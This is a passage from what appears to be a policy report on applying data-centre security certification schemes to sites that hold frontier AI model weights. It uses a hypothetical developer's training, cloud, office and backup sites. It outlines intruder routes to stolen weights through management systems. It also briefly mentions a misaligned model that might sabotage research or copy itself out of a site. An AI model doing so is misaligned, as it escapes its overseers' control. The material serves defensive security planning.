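In the first row, the primary and supporting sites are the same place. GSMA explained in 2021 that the audit focuses on the supplier's own room or cage, and that the data centre company takes part only as a subcontractor. Monty's GSMA certificate follows this pattern and lists one supporting site, a centre in Beirut where Monty's staff monitor the network and its security.

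GSMA (2024) certified the equipment of TP Global Operations, another eSIM supplier, in a Digital Realty building in London, with a backup in a second Digital Realty building in the Netherlands. The distance between them protects against a fire or a power cut, but less against theft if the landlord's staff or access system could open both buildings. A developer might therefore prefer a different landlord for its backup.

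The centralised type covers varied work. Valid's certificate lists a network and operations room in a Madrid office building, a few miles from its primary site. The supporting site in the 2024 GSMA certificate for AWS's Ohio and Paris regions provided "centralised governance of compliance" services, which seem to be more administrative than technical. An auditor of weights would care much more about an operations room, because someone there may be able to change the settings that keep the weights inside the data centre.

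One supplier can need several types of site. GSMA's (2025) certificate for Invigo, a supplier in Cyprus, lists an operations centre near Beirut, a Microsoft cloud region in France, and a second Lebanese site that hosts equipment and manages keys. The auditors assessed the operations centre remotely because of the conflict in the region. They marked the controls they could not fully check, but the certificate does not identify those controls. If an operations centre could access frontier weights, a customer would want to see the audit report before accepting controls that were not fully checked.

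### Scheduling and paying for the visits

A supplier can have its backup site audited straight after the primary site. This is the fastest route to certification, because the primary site can't be certified until its supporting sites have also passed. It also saves on travel. Alternatively, the supplier can leave a gap between the audits and use the findings from the primary site to fix the same problems at the backup, which makes a failed audit there less likely.

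GSMA's *SAS SM Costs Guidance* (2023) makes the supplier plan for the cost of auditing any supporting site it is responsible for, while an independently certified site pays for itself. In 2021 the standard audit of a backup site took three days, because many of its controls overlap with those at the primary site. If that is still typical, the fee for a GSMA member at 2024 prices, with the usual charge for a day's travel, would be:

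(3 + 1) × €4,200 = €16,800

Marlow could easily afford this for site D, so cost would be a poor reason to leave a backup store out of an audit.

### How ISO certificates sample sites

An organisation with many sites can hold a single ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for all of them. *Is my organization eligible for a multi-site certificate?*, a page from BSI, a large certification body, says the organisation needs a central office that controls processes such as internal audits, corrective action and management review. If the organisation meets further criteria, BSI audits only a sample of the sites each year.

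The minimum sample comes from a document called MD 1. The latest known edition is the one that IAF (2023) brought into force on 18 October 2023, though the organisation that took over from the IAF may have replaced it since. IAS's *IAF MD1* (2021), a summary of the previous edition by an American accreditation body, gives the formula. At the first audit, the auditors visit at least the square root of the number of sites. At each yearly follow-up they visit at least 0.6 times the square root, and they round up every time. For 25 similar sites:

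First audit: √25 = 5 visits

Each follow-up: 0.6 × √25 = 3 visits

Over the whole cycle: 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 visits

Even if the auditors never visit the same site twice, at least 14 sites go unvisited before renewal. The renewal audit covers another five, or four if the management system has worked well. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, explained in a 2023 answer about a company with two sites that auditors also examine the central office every time. The auditors had to visit both sites at the first audit and at renewal, and could alternate between them only in the intervening years. The formula therefore leaves out very little for a small company and a great deal for a large one.

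Certifiers can visit just a sample of sites only if the sites are similar enough for one to be evidence about another, and IAF notes that particular schemes may have their own requirements on sampling. For ISO/IEC 27001, certifiers also follow ISO/IEC 27006-1, whose 2015 predecessor required them to visit every site with significant risks before certification. If the current edition keeps that requirement, a careful certifier should visit every site that holds a frontier model. But the certifier decides which risks are significant, so a customer should ask which sites the auditors visited and when.

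The decision to sample also affects sites that join later. According to TÜV NORD CERT's *Changes to multisite certifications* (2019), the 2018 edition required a certifier that was not sampling to audit a new site before adding it to the certificate. A certifier that was sampling only had to consider whether to audit it first.

### Why sampling suits offices better than weights

Sampling works well for 25 sales offices that follow the same procedures. Auditors mainly want to know whether head office runs the system properly, and they can check that with a few visits. If one unvisited office has a bad lock, the company may lose that office's files.

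With weights, each site that holds a copy holds the whole model, so the company's overall security is roughly that of its worst site. Suppose each of the 25 sites has a 2% chance of a serious fault, independently of the others, and the auditors find and fix every fault at the 11 sites they visit. The chance that at least one of the other 14 has a serious fault is:

1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 25%

A 2% fault rate would leave a one in four chance that a thief could find a badly protected copy of the weights, although the same rate would be a good result for a chain of offices. That chance could be lower, because sites often share software and suppliers, and once auditors find a shared fault at one site, the company can fix it everywhere.

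### Site D under both approaches

D would be a supporting site under a scheme modelled on GSMA's. Auditors would visit it, and A's certificate would list it. The storage company could not normally get its own certificate under the 2021 eligibility rules, because D does only backup work.

The visit to D could be short if the checkpoints are encrypted before they arrive and the key is never kept there. The auditors would confirm both points and count the drives. They would also check how the storage company destroys old drives, because Marlow may save hundreds of checkpoints during a long run. Deleting unneeded checkpoints would reduce the number of copies to protect.

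The auditors should then ask how Marlow would recover if site A burned down. If the only key was at A, the checkpoints at D would be useless. Marlow therefore needs a second copy of the key elsewhere, perhaps in a safe at C, and that place needs an audit too. It would be easy to overlook because it holds no weights and doesn't seem like a data centre.

ISO-style sampling would give weaker evidence about D. If the storage company had 25 similar warehouses under one certificate, and its auditors chose 11 different ones at random over the cycle, the chance that they never visited D would be:

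14 ÷ 25 = 56%

The certificate would list D's address either way. Marlow could ask the storage company to have the certifier visit D, or send its own inspector. Strong encryption makes the gap more tolerable at D than at a site that runs the model.

### A model served from many regions

A developer with customers around the world may run its model in many cloud regions, to shorten delays or use whatever chips are available. Each region needs at least one full copy of the weights, and usually many, because every group of chips that runs the model has to load all the weights.

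Oracle, whose cloud business holds GSMA certification for 36 regions, gives an idea of the scale. Suppose Marlow ran its model in 36 regions and a certifier treated each region as one site under MD 1. The first audit would cover six regions and each follow-up four (0.6 × 6 = 3.6, rounded up):

6 + 4 + 4 = 14 regions visited, and 22 unvisited

GSMA's approach is better for this purpose because auditors normally visit some data centres in every region every year. GSMA also requires the audit plan for a region to list the data centres where sensitive assets are replicated. For weights, that list should cover copies that software makes automatically, such as the duplicates that cloud storage keeps in case a disk fails.

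GSMA's rules allow auditors to sample a smaller share of sites over time. In the same worked example, the provider's record is so good that GSMA and the auditors eventually agree to treat all of Europe as a single region. GSMA has also relaxed its position on cloud providers that are supporting sites on a client's certificate. In 2021 it said that sampling their data centres was not normally possible, but the current Methodology permits it on the same conditions as for a certified region. Both changes are reasonable for eSIM services, where an operator can replace a stolen key. A scheme for weights should probably adopt neither and instead require a visit to every building that runs the model.

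If that is too many visits, Marlow could serve its best model from fewer regions and offer a smaller, less valuable model in the rest, though some customers would get slower answers.

### The SL5 draft's rules for several facilities

Thiergart and colleagues allow a developer's secure network to span several places, including offices in other cities, but require every facility on it, including supporting sites, to meet all the SL5 requirements. Links between facilities are encrypted twice in series, by devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

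If Marlow followed the draft, the office at C would need the same kind of secure construction as A before its staff could connect. D would be affected even without a network connection, because the draft's secure areas include places that store protected information. Marlow might argue that encrypted checkpoints don't count, since a thief would get only scrambled data, but this argument is weaker at SL5 than at lower levels. The attackers that SL5 is meant to stop could keep the drives for years while they tried to steal the key.

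Each Weight Enclave, the isolated network that handles the weights directly, must stay within one facility. A developer can have several enclaves, but anything too large for an enclave's capped outgoing link must travel between them on encrypted physical media. A full checkpoint could take months to cross such a link, so in practice every backup would leave A on a drive. Marlow would have to decide how often to send one, since daily deliveries give a thief more chances to intercept a drive than weekly ones, but with weekly deliveries a fire at A could destroy up to a week of training.

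The cost is much greater for a developer that wants to train one model at several sites. In a common method, each site works on different data and calculates a gradient, a list of suggested adjustments with one number for each weight. The sites then combine their gradients so that their copies of the model stay identical. With a trillion weights at two bytes per number, each site's gradient is as large as the model itself, at two terabytes. A drive can carry that much every day, but the sites normally combine their results after every training step. If a step took 20 seconds:

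86,400 seconds per day ÷ 20 = 4,320 steps per day

With one delivery a day, the sites would make an exchange every 4,320 steps instead of every step. Their copies would drift apart, and combining them might produce a worse model or waste much of the work. Compressing the gradients would shrink the files but not speed up the courier.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may prove infeasible under this rule. As a speculative workaround, they suggest that sites exchange gradients on physical drives once a day during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. This stage might tolerate the delay better because much of the computing goes into the attempts, which each site can generate alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

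They are unsure whether encrypted links over long distances could withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series, and they ask for evidence. A developer choosing sites now for 2028 or 2029 can't wait for the answer. The cautious choice would be to do all the training for its most valuable model at one site, which means finding one with enough power.

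## How are administrators who work from elsewhere treated?

An administrator can restart a server, change its settings or copy its data without entering the building, so guards and locks do not stop someone who has stolen that administrator's login. Such remote work is routine. According to GSMA, cloud providers normally manage security for a whole region from a separate central facility.

The stricter schemes assess the place or computer an administrator connects from. GSMA usually audits the place. US federal controls for high-impact systems require comparable security on the computer. The SL5 draft would allow connections only from rooms that meet the same standard as the data centre.

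### What the management plane can reach

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. The layout comes from scientific supercomputers, where administrators use the management zone to configure machines, allocate storage, manage accounts and run audits. An intruder who controlled that zone might be able to create an account, use it and then delete the evidence. The draft leaves the building, site perimeter and staff to a separate project, so an assessor would need both to judge a whole site.

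| Part of the management plane | What administrators use it for | What an intruder with the same access might do |
|---|---|---|
| Baseboard management controller, a small computer inside each server | Restarting the server, viewing its screen and reinstalling its software | Start the server with different software, then read any storage it can unlock |
| Firmware update system | Updating the low-level software in servers, chips and network equipment | Install altered firmware that survives a reinstallation |
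| Job scheduler | Deciding which programs run on which machines | Run a program on machines that already hold decrypted weights |
| Network manager | Setting routes, firewalls and speed limits | Open a path out of the site, or raise the limit on outgoing data |

A baseboard controller has its own processor and often its own network connection. It works whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is off. Security software on the server usually can't monitor the controller, so an intruder there is hard to detect.

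The job scheduler may offer an intruder an easier route to the weights. Encryption offers little protection there, because the intruder's program runs on machines that are supposed to decrypt the model, and the program can look like any other job.

The network manager matters because a limit on outgoing data works only if an intruder can't change it. Suppose someone at site C, Marlow's office, can raise the limit at site A from 400 kilobytes an hour to the link's full 10 gigabits per second. A thief with that person's login could then send out the two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. The SL5 draft reduces this danger by building the limit into hardware.

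### GSMA's rules for remote access

GSMA's *FS.18 SAS Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines* (2023), which has since been revised, contains the most detailed of these rules. They are again only a possible model for weights. Access counts as remote if the user is anywhere outside the site's certified secure area, even in an office down the corridor.

The rules for remote users depend on what they can do. Someone who only monitors the systems connects through a buffer network and must not see sensitive data, including firewall rules, which would help an attacker. A user can also trigger a pre-defined service, such as a fixed data-processing task, under similar limits. Users may do this from outside a high-security area if the company has fully assessed the risk, but they cannot manage keys this way.

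GSMA considers interactive access, such as a command line on a server or firewall, the riskiest. The administrator must work from a designated, physically controlled place, on a computer at least as well protected as the system it connects to. In most cases the auditors have to audit that place, and they check that:

- the company owns the workstations, has approved each one in advance and keeps them up to date
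- only people who need to be in the room can enter it
- the workstations use a local network that serves no other purpose and that nobody can reach from outside the room
- the connection is encrypted, and logging in takes more than a password
- administrators pass through "jump hosts", which are servers that control and record access to each part of the data centre's network
- the logs cover every session, and nobody can alter them.

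A remote access site can be quite small. GSMA's certificate for Valid, an eSIM supplier near Madrid, describes its supporting site in a city office building partly as a "Remote Access Room".

If administrators use a web portal instead of connecting directly to a server, the audit may cover the portal too. The auditors can also reject a risk that the company is willing to accept, if they think it endangers the wider eSIM system. Auditors of data centres that store model weights would need the same power, because a stolen model could harm people who had no say in the developer's decision to accept the risk.

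Once the cloud regions in GSMA's example are certified, auditors visit some of their 30 data centres every year but visit the Chicago centre that manages them only every two years. This schedule would suit model weights less well, because an intruder at the Chicago centre might reach all 30 data centres, while a broken lock at one data centre affects only that one. A scheme for weights should probably have auditors visit the management centre at least as often as they visit data centres.

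GSMA's requirements do not mention home working, but they effectively rule it out for interactive access because the company does not control who enters an employee's home. The scheme allows exceptions for less secure sites, but only if they belong to the company or a supplier under contract and the auditors accept the risk assessment in advance. The session must be temporary, with no way to export data, and a "virtual escort" at a certified site must watch it live and be able to end it. It is less clear whether someone at home could monitor systems or trigger a fixed task, because the rules on secure rooms seem to apply to those connections too.

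Even a session that blocks file transfers sends out a picture of the screen. An intruder could run a program that displays the weights as patterns of dots, and record them at the other end. If the session used 5 megabits per second, the 0.5-terabyte compressed model would take at least:

4,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 5,000,000 bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days

Ten sessions at once could cut this time to less than a day. Remote sessions therefore have to count towards a site's limit on outgoing data. At RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 111 bytes per second, a full screen of plain text (1,920 characters) would take 17 seconds to arrive. Marlow could hardly administer a data centre at that speed, so a limit this low would in practice require administrators on site.

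### US federal controls

FedRAMP and the US defence cloud authorisations both draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The controls apply to any weights held in an authorised system, but NIST did not design them specifically for weights.

The remote access control, AC-17, requires an organisation to set conditions for each type of remote connection and authorise it before anyone uses it. For moderate- and high-impact systems, the organisation must also monitor the connections automatically, encrypt them, route them through managed entry points and allow administrative commands only for documented needs.

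A separate control, MA-4, covers nonlocal maintenance, meaning diagnosis and repair over a network. The organisation must approve and monitor the work, use strong authentication, keep records and close the connection afterwards. For high-impact systems, the computer used for maintenance must have security comparable to that of the system it services. Otherwise staff must remove the faulty component from the system and wipe it before the remote work starts, then inspect it for malicious software before reconnecting it.

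These controls are more flexible than GSMA's. They do not require an auditor to visit every room from which an administrator connects. PE-17, the control on alternate work sites, allows an organisation to approve private homes if it specifies security measures for them and assesses whether the measures work. A cloud service could therefore have FedRAMP High status while some administrators worked from home, if the authorising official accepted the arrangement.

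### The SL5 draft

The SL5 draft builds on SP 800-53 but would remove most of this flexibility. Its secure network has no outside connection, so an administrator could not log in from home or a hotel.

Thiergart and colleagues allow staff to work in a different city from the machines, such as San Francisco, but only inside a Red Zone. Critical operations on protected models also need approval from two people.

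If a training run failed overnight, someone would have to travel to a Red Zone, unless the developer staffed one around the clock.

### The digital escorts

Remote administration can undermine a government authorisation. In July 2025, for example, ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. US citizens with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", supervised the engineers' work.

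ProPublica found that, from 2011, cloud companies that wanted to sell to the US government had to establish how they would ensure that staff working with federal data had the right access authorisations and background checks. The Defense Department also had citizenship requirements for people who handled sensitive data. ProPublica reported that Microsoft developed the escort arrangement to satisfy defence officials who were worried about its foreign employees, so the company was trying to meet the rules, at least formally.

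In practice, many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to police the engineers. An escort with a clearance may be trustworthy and still fail to recognise a harmful command. SP 800-53's control on maintenance staff, MA-5, addresses this problem by requiring that workers who lack the required access authorisation be supervised by someone with both that authorisation and technical competence. GSMA's guidance on virtual escorts has no similar competence requirement, though its ban on exporting data gives some protection if the escort misses something.

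Microsoft repeatedly said that it had told the government about the arrangement. But in a security plan it submitted to the Defense Department, which ProPublica obtained, Microsoft did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. The company declined to comment on the omissions. It may have told some officials in another way, but anyone who relied on the plan would not have learned where the engineers were. ProPublica also found that Pentagon officials under three presidents had not noticed the arrangement, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account.

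Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems", and he launched a review. An audit followed, although ProPublica reported in August that it was unclear who would carry it out. Microsoft said in July that it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department. It would not say whether engineers in other countries might replace them, or whether it would keep using escorts. It also confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for government customers.

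In September the department changed its requirements for cloud vendors, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Vendors could no longer use staff based in China to work on the department's systems, and they had to keep a digital record of maintenance by their foreign engineers. The record-keeping requirement implies that the department still allowed some foreign engineers, so the rules were narrower than Hegseth's statement.

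ProPublica described a serious vulnerability, not a known theft, but the case matters for weights because Marlow would be in much the same position at site B as the Defense Department was. The cloud provider's engineers maintain the machines that hold Marlow's decrypted model, and a list of certified data centres would not show where those engineers work. GSMA's method might have caught the vulnerability earlier, since the audit plan for a cloud region must list any remote site with access to sensitive data. But it would still depend on the provider disclosing every such site to the auditors. Marlow should ask for the engineers' locations in its contract and find out whether the people who review the engineers' commands can understand those commands.

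### Marlow's office

Marlow has more control over site C because its own staff work there. Suppose twelve of those staff have some form of access to site A.

| Staff at C | What they can do at A | Route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Four monitoring staff | See alerts, temperatures and faults | None, if their access is truly read-only |
| Three hardware administrators | Restart servers, reinstall software and update firmware | Start a server with altered software |
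| Two scheduler administrators | Start, stop and move jobs | Run a program that copies the model |
| Two network administrators | Change firewall rules and the limit on outgoing data | Open a path for someone else to use |
| One account administrator | Create accounts and grant privileges | Give anyone any of the access above |

Eight of the twelve could help a thief obtain the weights.

If Marlow leaves C out of scope, auditors could approve A without seeing the office. A thief might only need to get past the landlord's receptionist and find an unlocked workstation. The logs at A would show an approved computer and a familiar name. GSMA would not normally accept this exclusion for interactive access. Under ISO/IEC 27001, Marlow could still exclude the office from the certificate's scope.

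**If C is certified as a remote access site,** Marlow could set aside one locked room for the eight administrators and leave the rest of the office as it is. A's certificate would list C as a supporting site. An outsider would then have to break into a controlled room or take over one of its workstations, but a dishonest administrator could still abuse legitimate access. Marlow should therefore require a second person to approve new accounts and any change to the limit on outgoing data. It should also keep the logs on a system that none of the eight can alter.

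**If Marlow holds C to the same standard as A,** the room becomes a Red Zone under the SL5 draft. At the prices given earlier for government secure rooms, 1,000 square feet would cost between $350,000 and $1 million to build, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Staffing would be harder. Under the draft's two-person rule, keeping the room open around the clock would take:

168 hours per week × 2 people ÷ 40 hours each = 8.4, or at least nine full-time staff

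Marlow's eight administrators could not cover this even without holidays or sick leave. Moving them to A might be simpler, because A would need its own Red Zone and two-person shifts anyway. C could then go back to being an ordinary office with no connection to the weights. However, some administrators might refuse to move.

A dedicated remote access room is probably enough for a developer trying to keep out criminals, if combined with the checks on insiders. It would be much less convincing against the states that SL5 is meant to stop, because they could target the equipment or recruit one of the staff.

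### Vendors and AI agents

Marlow would also need help from the companies that make its chips, servers and network equipment. Under GSMA's rules, a company must declare any third-party remote support before the audit begins, and the auditors normally examine the third party as a supporting site. A large chip supplier would not want a separate audit for each customer, so a scheme for weights would need to let one audit count towards several certificates, as GSMA does.

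The SP 800-53 alternative would work well for a single broken server. Marlow could take it out of the cluster, wipe its drives and let the vendor connect to it on a separate network. But some faults appear only when thousands of machines work together, and Marlow could not disconnect and wipe the whole cluster each time. Under the SL5 draft, the vendor could not connect remotely, so its engineers would have to visit under escort or work from diagnostic files that Marlow had checked and sent out.

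Accreditation rules barely cover AI agents with administrator rights. GSMA requires authorisation for every account, including administrator and "machine" accounts, so an agent's account would need approval. Its rules on secure rooms are harder to apply to an agent, because they are written for a person at a workstation. If Marlow used an agent running at site B to administer site A, an auditor could reasonably treat B as a remote access site.

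Thiergart and colleagues go further and treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat, because it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the site. They expect many defences against hostile states to help against this threat too, but version 0.1 of the draft has no measures specifically for misaligned models. Keeping the models' experiments outside the Weight Enclaves would give less protection if Marlow let an AI agent administer an enclave.

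## What does a certificate cover, and when does it lapse?

A certificate covers the sites, activities and systems that the auditors assessed, and it usually has an end date. Customers may have to stop relying on it sooner if the site depends on another whose certificate ends first, or opens a room that no auditor has assessed. Most of the examples below come from GSMA's eSIM scheme, which does not cover model weights but could serve as a template because its certificates are unusually specific about dates and supporting sites.

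### Reading a certificate line by line

GSMA's certificate for Valid, the eSIM supplier near Madrid, has most of the features that a reader should look for.

| Line on the certificate | Entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Site address | A street address in Coslada, outside Madrid | The primary site |
| Certificate number | VD-MD-SM-0628 | Apparently the supplier, city, scheme and month of expiry |
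| Valid to | June 2028 | The end date, if every supporting site stays certified |
| Versions of the rules | Standard 4.1, requirements 11.1 | What the auditors assessed the site against |
| eSIM services for machines | In scope for local and cloud hosting | Valid may use its own machines or a certified cloud |
| Preparing profiles for phones | In scope for local and cloud hosting | Same |
| Data centre operations and management | In scope | Valid's running of its own infrastructure |
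| Discovery service | Out of scope | No finding, good or bad |
| Remote manager for connected devices | In scope for cloud hosting | No finding if Valid runs it on its own machines |
| Notes and exclusions | None | No qualifications |
| Supporting site 1 | An operations and remote access room in Madrid, to June 2028 | Staff can reach the systems from here |
| Supporting site 2 | Two AWS regions, "See AWS certificate" | The reader must look up the end date |

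The hosting entries would be just as important on a certificate for weights. If Marlow's certificate listed training as "in scope for local hosting", it would cover training at site A, where Marlow's staff have physical access to the machines, but not a training run moved to the cloud region at B because A was full.

In the small print, GSMA adds that Valid met the requirements during the audit and showed "an ability and intent to sustain compliance". Valid is responsible for staying compliant afterwards. GSMA and the auditing companies exclude liability for losses from a breach, as far as the law allows.

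Customers also need the latest version of a certificate. GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Valid Soluciones Tecnologicas SAU Madrid Spain 0626 2* (2024), the earlier certificate for the same address, cites older rules and lists only one AWS region. It describes the Madrid office as a network and operations service and doesn't mention a remote access room. Valid may have added the room since, or GSMA may have described the office more fully in the later certificate.

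The address at the top of a certificate may be an office rather than a data centre. GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Torrion River FZCO Dubai UAE 0426* (2025) names a "Remote Administration Room" in a Dubai office building as the certified site. Data centre operations are out of scope, and the machines are in a Google cloud region listed under supporting sites. If a scheme for weights copied this arrangement, it could issue a certificate for Marlow's office at C, and a customer who read only the first few lines might think it covered the building that holds the weights.

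The list of supporting sites can also show where a supplier's engineers work. For Idemia's site in Virginia, GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Idemia America Corp. Sterling USA 0126 2* (2024) lists remote service management from Poland, Romania and India, with a street address for each. A customer would have to ask what the engineers at each address can do, because the certificate does not describe it.

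### Notes, exclusions and vague scopes

Some of the most important information on a certificate is in its notes. GSMA's certificate for Kigen's Dublin site lists the remote manager for connected devices as in scope. GSMA notes that the controls worked in live operation, but that the service had not yet communicated with any GSMA-certified devices. A certificate for site A might need a similar note if the auditors visited when the hall held only a small test model.

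Asterisks on GSMA's certificate for Invigo, the supplier in Cyprus, have the same effect. They mark two of the four activities in scope as provisional, which means those two had yet to pass a wet audit.

Monty UK, which rents space in a London data centre, has received two consecutive certificates that each record a mostly remote audit. On the first, valid to February 2026, GSMA cites travel restrictions and its Covid-19 policy. On the second, valid to February 2027, it cites the restrictions without mentioning Covid-19. GSMA introduced the pandemic rules to certify sites that auditors could not reach, and wrote in its *SAS-SM Covid-19 Methodology Variations* (2021) that nobody knew how long the restrictions would last. Because the exception was still in use years later, a scheme for weights should probably set a limit, such as allowing one remote audit before requiring a full visit.

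ISO certificates can be far less informative. BSI lists an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the Bank of New York Mellon at an address in Surrey, England. The entire scope is "Datacenter Activities", and the entry names no systems, exclusions or supporting sites. The bank's security may be excellent, but if Marlow's certificate had this scope, a customer could not tell whether it covered backups, remote administrators or a particular hall.

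The certificate is for the 2022 edition of the standard, but the entry also gives a start date of October 2015, which is probably when the bank was first certified. GSMA normally keeps the similar date on its own list after a lapse of up to three months, a sale of the site, or a move to another building in the same city with much the same staff and processes. An early date is therefore evidence of long experience, but the current building may be new.

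Some cloud certificates don't list the buildings they cover. GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate AWS France 1022* (2021) lists eight data centres in the Paris region by code, but on the 2024 certificate for Ohio and Paris, GSMA asks readers to request the codes from AWS. Keeping the list private makes some sense for data centres that store weights, because a public list would help a thief choose a target. But Marlow would need to see it, so the scheme owner could put it in a confidential annex for customers.

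Two certificates with the same main scope can also differ in what they cover. Microsoft's 2024 certificate included a service that rents out hardware security modules, while AWS's excluded that type of service. AWS's *GSMA Security Certification*, a web page about the accreditation, lists key management and the handling of sensitive data among the sections that the auditors omitted, so a client's own audit has to cover them.

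### How long each finding lasts

| Finding | How long it lasts | Routine checks before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| SAS-SM, provisional | 9 months | The wet audit |
| SAS-SM, first full certificate | Normally 1 year | None |
| SAS-SM, renewed certificate | Normally 2 years | None |
| SAS-SM, cloud region | Normally 1 year | None |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | 3 years | An audit each year |
| SOC 2 report on a period | No end date, but it describes only the past, often 12 months | None |
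| FedRAMP authorisation | As long as the government accepts the results of monitoring | Monthly vulnerability scans and a yearly independent assessment |
| SCIF accreditation | Until the agency withdraws it | A re-evaluation at least every 5 years |

Under GSMA's rules, a supplier can start the renewal process up to three months before its certificate ends. If it passes before then, the new certificate starts when the old one ends. The auditors can shorten the certification period if the site plans major changes, relies on new and untested systems, or has repeatedly failed to maintain its controls. They can also give an exceptionally good new site two years instead of one. GSMA does not normally extend certificates, but it may allow a short extension while a site finishes a major change. The extension does not change the next certificate's end date.

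The rules are unclear about when a new site's first year begins. One passage in the Methodology counts from the dry audit, and another from the wet audit, which could be nine months later.

Two years without a routine visit would be too long for site A, because Marlow might replace its machines, rewrite its training software and hire dozens of people in that time. ISO's audits are yearly, which is better, but each one covers only part of the system, and the auditors may not test the controls that matter most for protecting weights.

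A SOC 2 report has a different weakness, which is that it only covers the past. OpenAI's latest covers July 2025 to June 2026, so anyone who reads it in January 2027 learns nothing about the previous six months. Companies often fill such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which they state that their controls have not changed significantly, but no auditor has tested that claim.

FedRAMP's monitoring produces the most up-to-date evidence of the five. Under its long-standing process, which the programme has been revising since 2025, the provider scans its systems every month and reports what it has and hasn't fixed. These scans find missing software updates but not physical security failures, such as a hole in a wall or a guard who has stopped checking badges.

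The five-year interval for SCIFs is longer, but it works alongside strict control of changes. The site's security manager must tell the accrediting official about changes that affect security, and the official can suspend or revoke the accreditation if conditions become unsatisfactory. A long interval is much more reasonable when somebody must approve each change to the room than when auditors learn of changes only at the next renewal.

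### When another site's certificate ends first

Under GSMA's rules, a primary site's certification lapses if the certification of any supporting site or cloud region lapses. The earliest end date on the page is therefore more important than the one at the top.

A certificate's expiry date can be much later than those of its supporting sites. GSMA's certificate for Giesecke+Devrient's site in Atlanta runs to March 2027, but a supporting network operations centre in Barcelona was certified only to June 2025. For the Atlanta certificate to last its full term, the Barcelona centre had to renew 21 months before that certificate's expiry date. Invigo's certificate ran to March 2026, but the Lebanese data centre that hosted some of its equipment and managed keys was certified only to September 2025.

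Certificates sometimes omit the earliest date on which they could lapse. GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Thales DIS France SAS La Ciotat France 0127* (2025) is valid until January 2027, on condition that a supporting site stays certified, but it gives "See Google certificate" in place of that site's end date. Cloud regions normally renew their certificates every year, so a two-year certificate that relies on a cloud region depends on another company renewing at least once, and often twice.

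GSMA reissues the primary site's certificate whenever a supporting site with a different end date renews. A customer should check GSMA's public list of certified sites instead of relying on a saved PDF, which looks the same after GSMA has withdrawn the certificate.

### Changes that a site must report

A certified supplier or cloud provider must notify GSMA of any major change it plans within the audited area. The Methodology gives examples of such changes. GSMA and the auditors then decide whether they need another audit. If they do, the supplier must host it within three months.

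| Change | Does the supplier have to notify GSMA? |
|---|---|
| Moving sensitive work to new premises, or to another part of the same site | Yes |
| Enlarging or rebuilding a room where sensitive work takes place | Yes |
| Selling the site | Yes |
| Changing the design or security level of a sensitive network | Yes |
| Replacing the site's security manager | Yes |
| Dropping a staff screening step, or scanning for vulnerabilities less often | Yes |
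| Opening a new data centre in a certified cloud region | Yes, if it affects the certified services |
| Replacing a firewall with a new one that applies the same rules | Not normally |
| Rearranging a server room while the cameras still cover it | Not normally |

The examples don't include new remote access, although it would often change the design of the network, and the auditors would normally need to inspect the place where the administrators work. Because a new login from another city can expose the model more than a new wall can, a scheme for weights should list new remote access by name.

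The exemption for like-for-like replacements would be useful at site A, where technicians might replace failed chips every week. It should not extend to a new type of chip, which may protect its memory differently.

A breach does not automatically end a site's certificate under these rules. Sites that manage digital certificates must notify GSMA of any security incident involving the people, systems or places that handle those certificates and their keys. They must also report moving the keys for GSMA's certificates to a new location. The Methodology does not set a deadline for any of these notices. A scheme for weights would need a deadline in hours and a duty to report that covers every site with access to a copy.

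Marlow might not hear about a reported change. If the colocation company sold the building at A, these rules would require it to notify GSMA, but the Methodology does not require GSMA to tell the site's customers. Marlow's contract with the colocation company should therefore include a duty to report such changes to Marlow, alongside the duty to report incidents.

Other schemes direct these notices to different people:

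- **ISO/IEC 27001.** Under the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rules for certifiers, a company must promptly tell its certifier about major changes, including new owners and new sites. The certifier can arrange an audit at short notice, suspend the certificate (usually for no more than six months), narrow its scope or withdraw it.
- **SOC 2.** A company has no certificate to suspend and, under the standard itself, nobody to notify. Its next report should describe any serious incident that resulted from a failure of its controls.
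- **FedRAMP.** The provider reports incidents to its government customers and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, within an hour of identifying them under the long-standing procedures. The official who authorised the system can withdraw the authorisation.

Suspension would mainly be useful for stopping Marlow from putting its next model in the same building before someone had found and fixed the fault. It would do nothing about a model that a thief had already copied.

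### Marlow's four certificates and a new hall

Suppose all four of Marlow's sites hold findings under a scheme for weights that borrows GSMA's rules. The end dates are:

| Site | End date | Does A depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: training hall | June 2028 | |
| B: cloud region | March 2028 | No |
| C: administrators' office | September 2027 | Yes |
| D: backup store | December 2027 | Yes |

A's assurance ends on the earliest date among its own and those of the sites it depends on:

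Earliest of June 2028 (A), September 2027 (C) and December 2027 (D) = September 2027

This is nine months before the date on A's own certificate. If C renews on time for another two years, the earliest date becomes December 2027. If D then renews as well, A's accreditation lasts until June 2028. B's date does not affect A, because training can continue while the cloud region is out of certification. Marlow should still remove its model from B if B's certification lapses, since B holds a complete copy.

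The list of dependencies must also be complete for the calculation to be correct. If the spare key to D's checkpoints were in a safe at a fifth site whose certificate ended in May 2027, A's assurance would end then too.

Suppose Marlow opens a second hall at A in January 2027, in the same building. The address on A's certificate does not change, so a customer could not tell from the certificate that a hall had been added unless it named individual halls or floors. The September 2027 end date still applies to the first hall, but the second has no accreditation to lapse because no auditor has assessed it.

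How long the new hall would operate without an assessment depends on the scheme.

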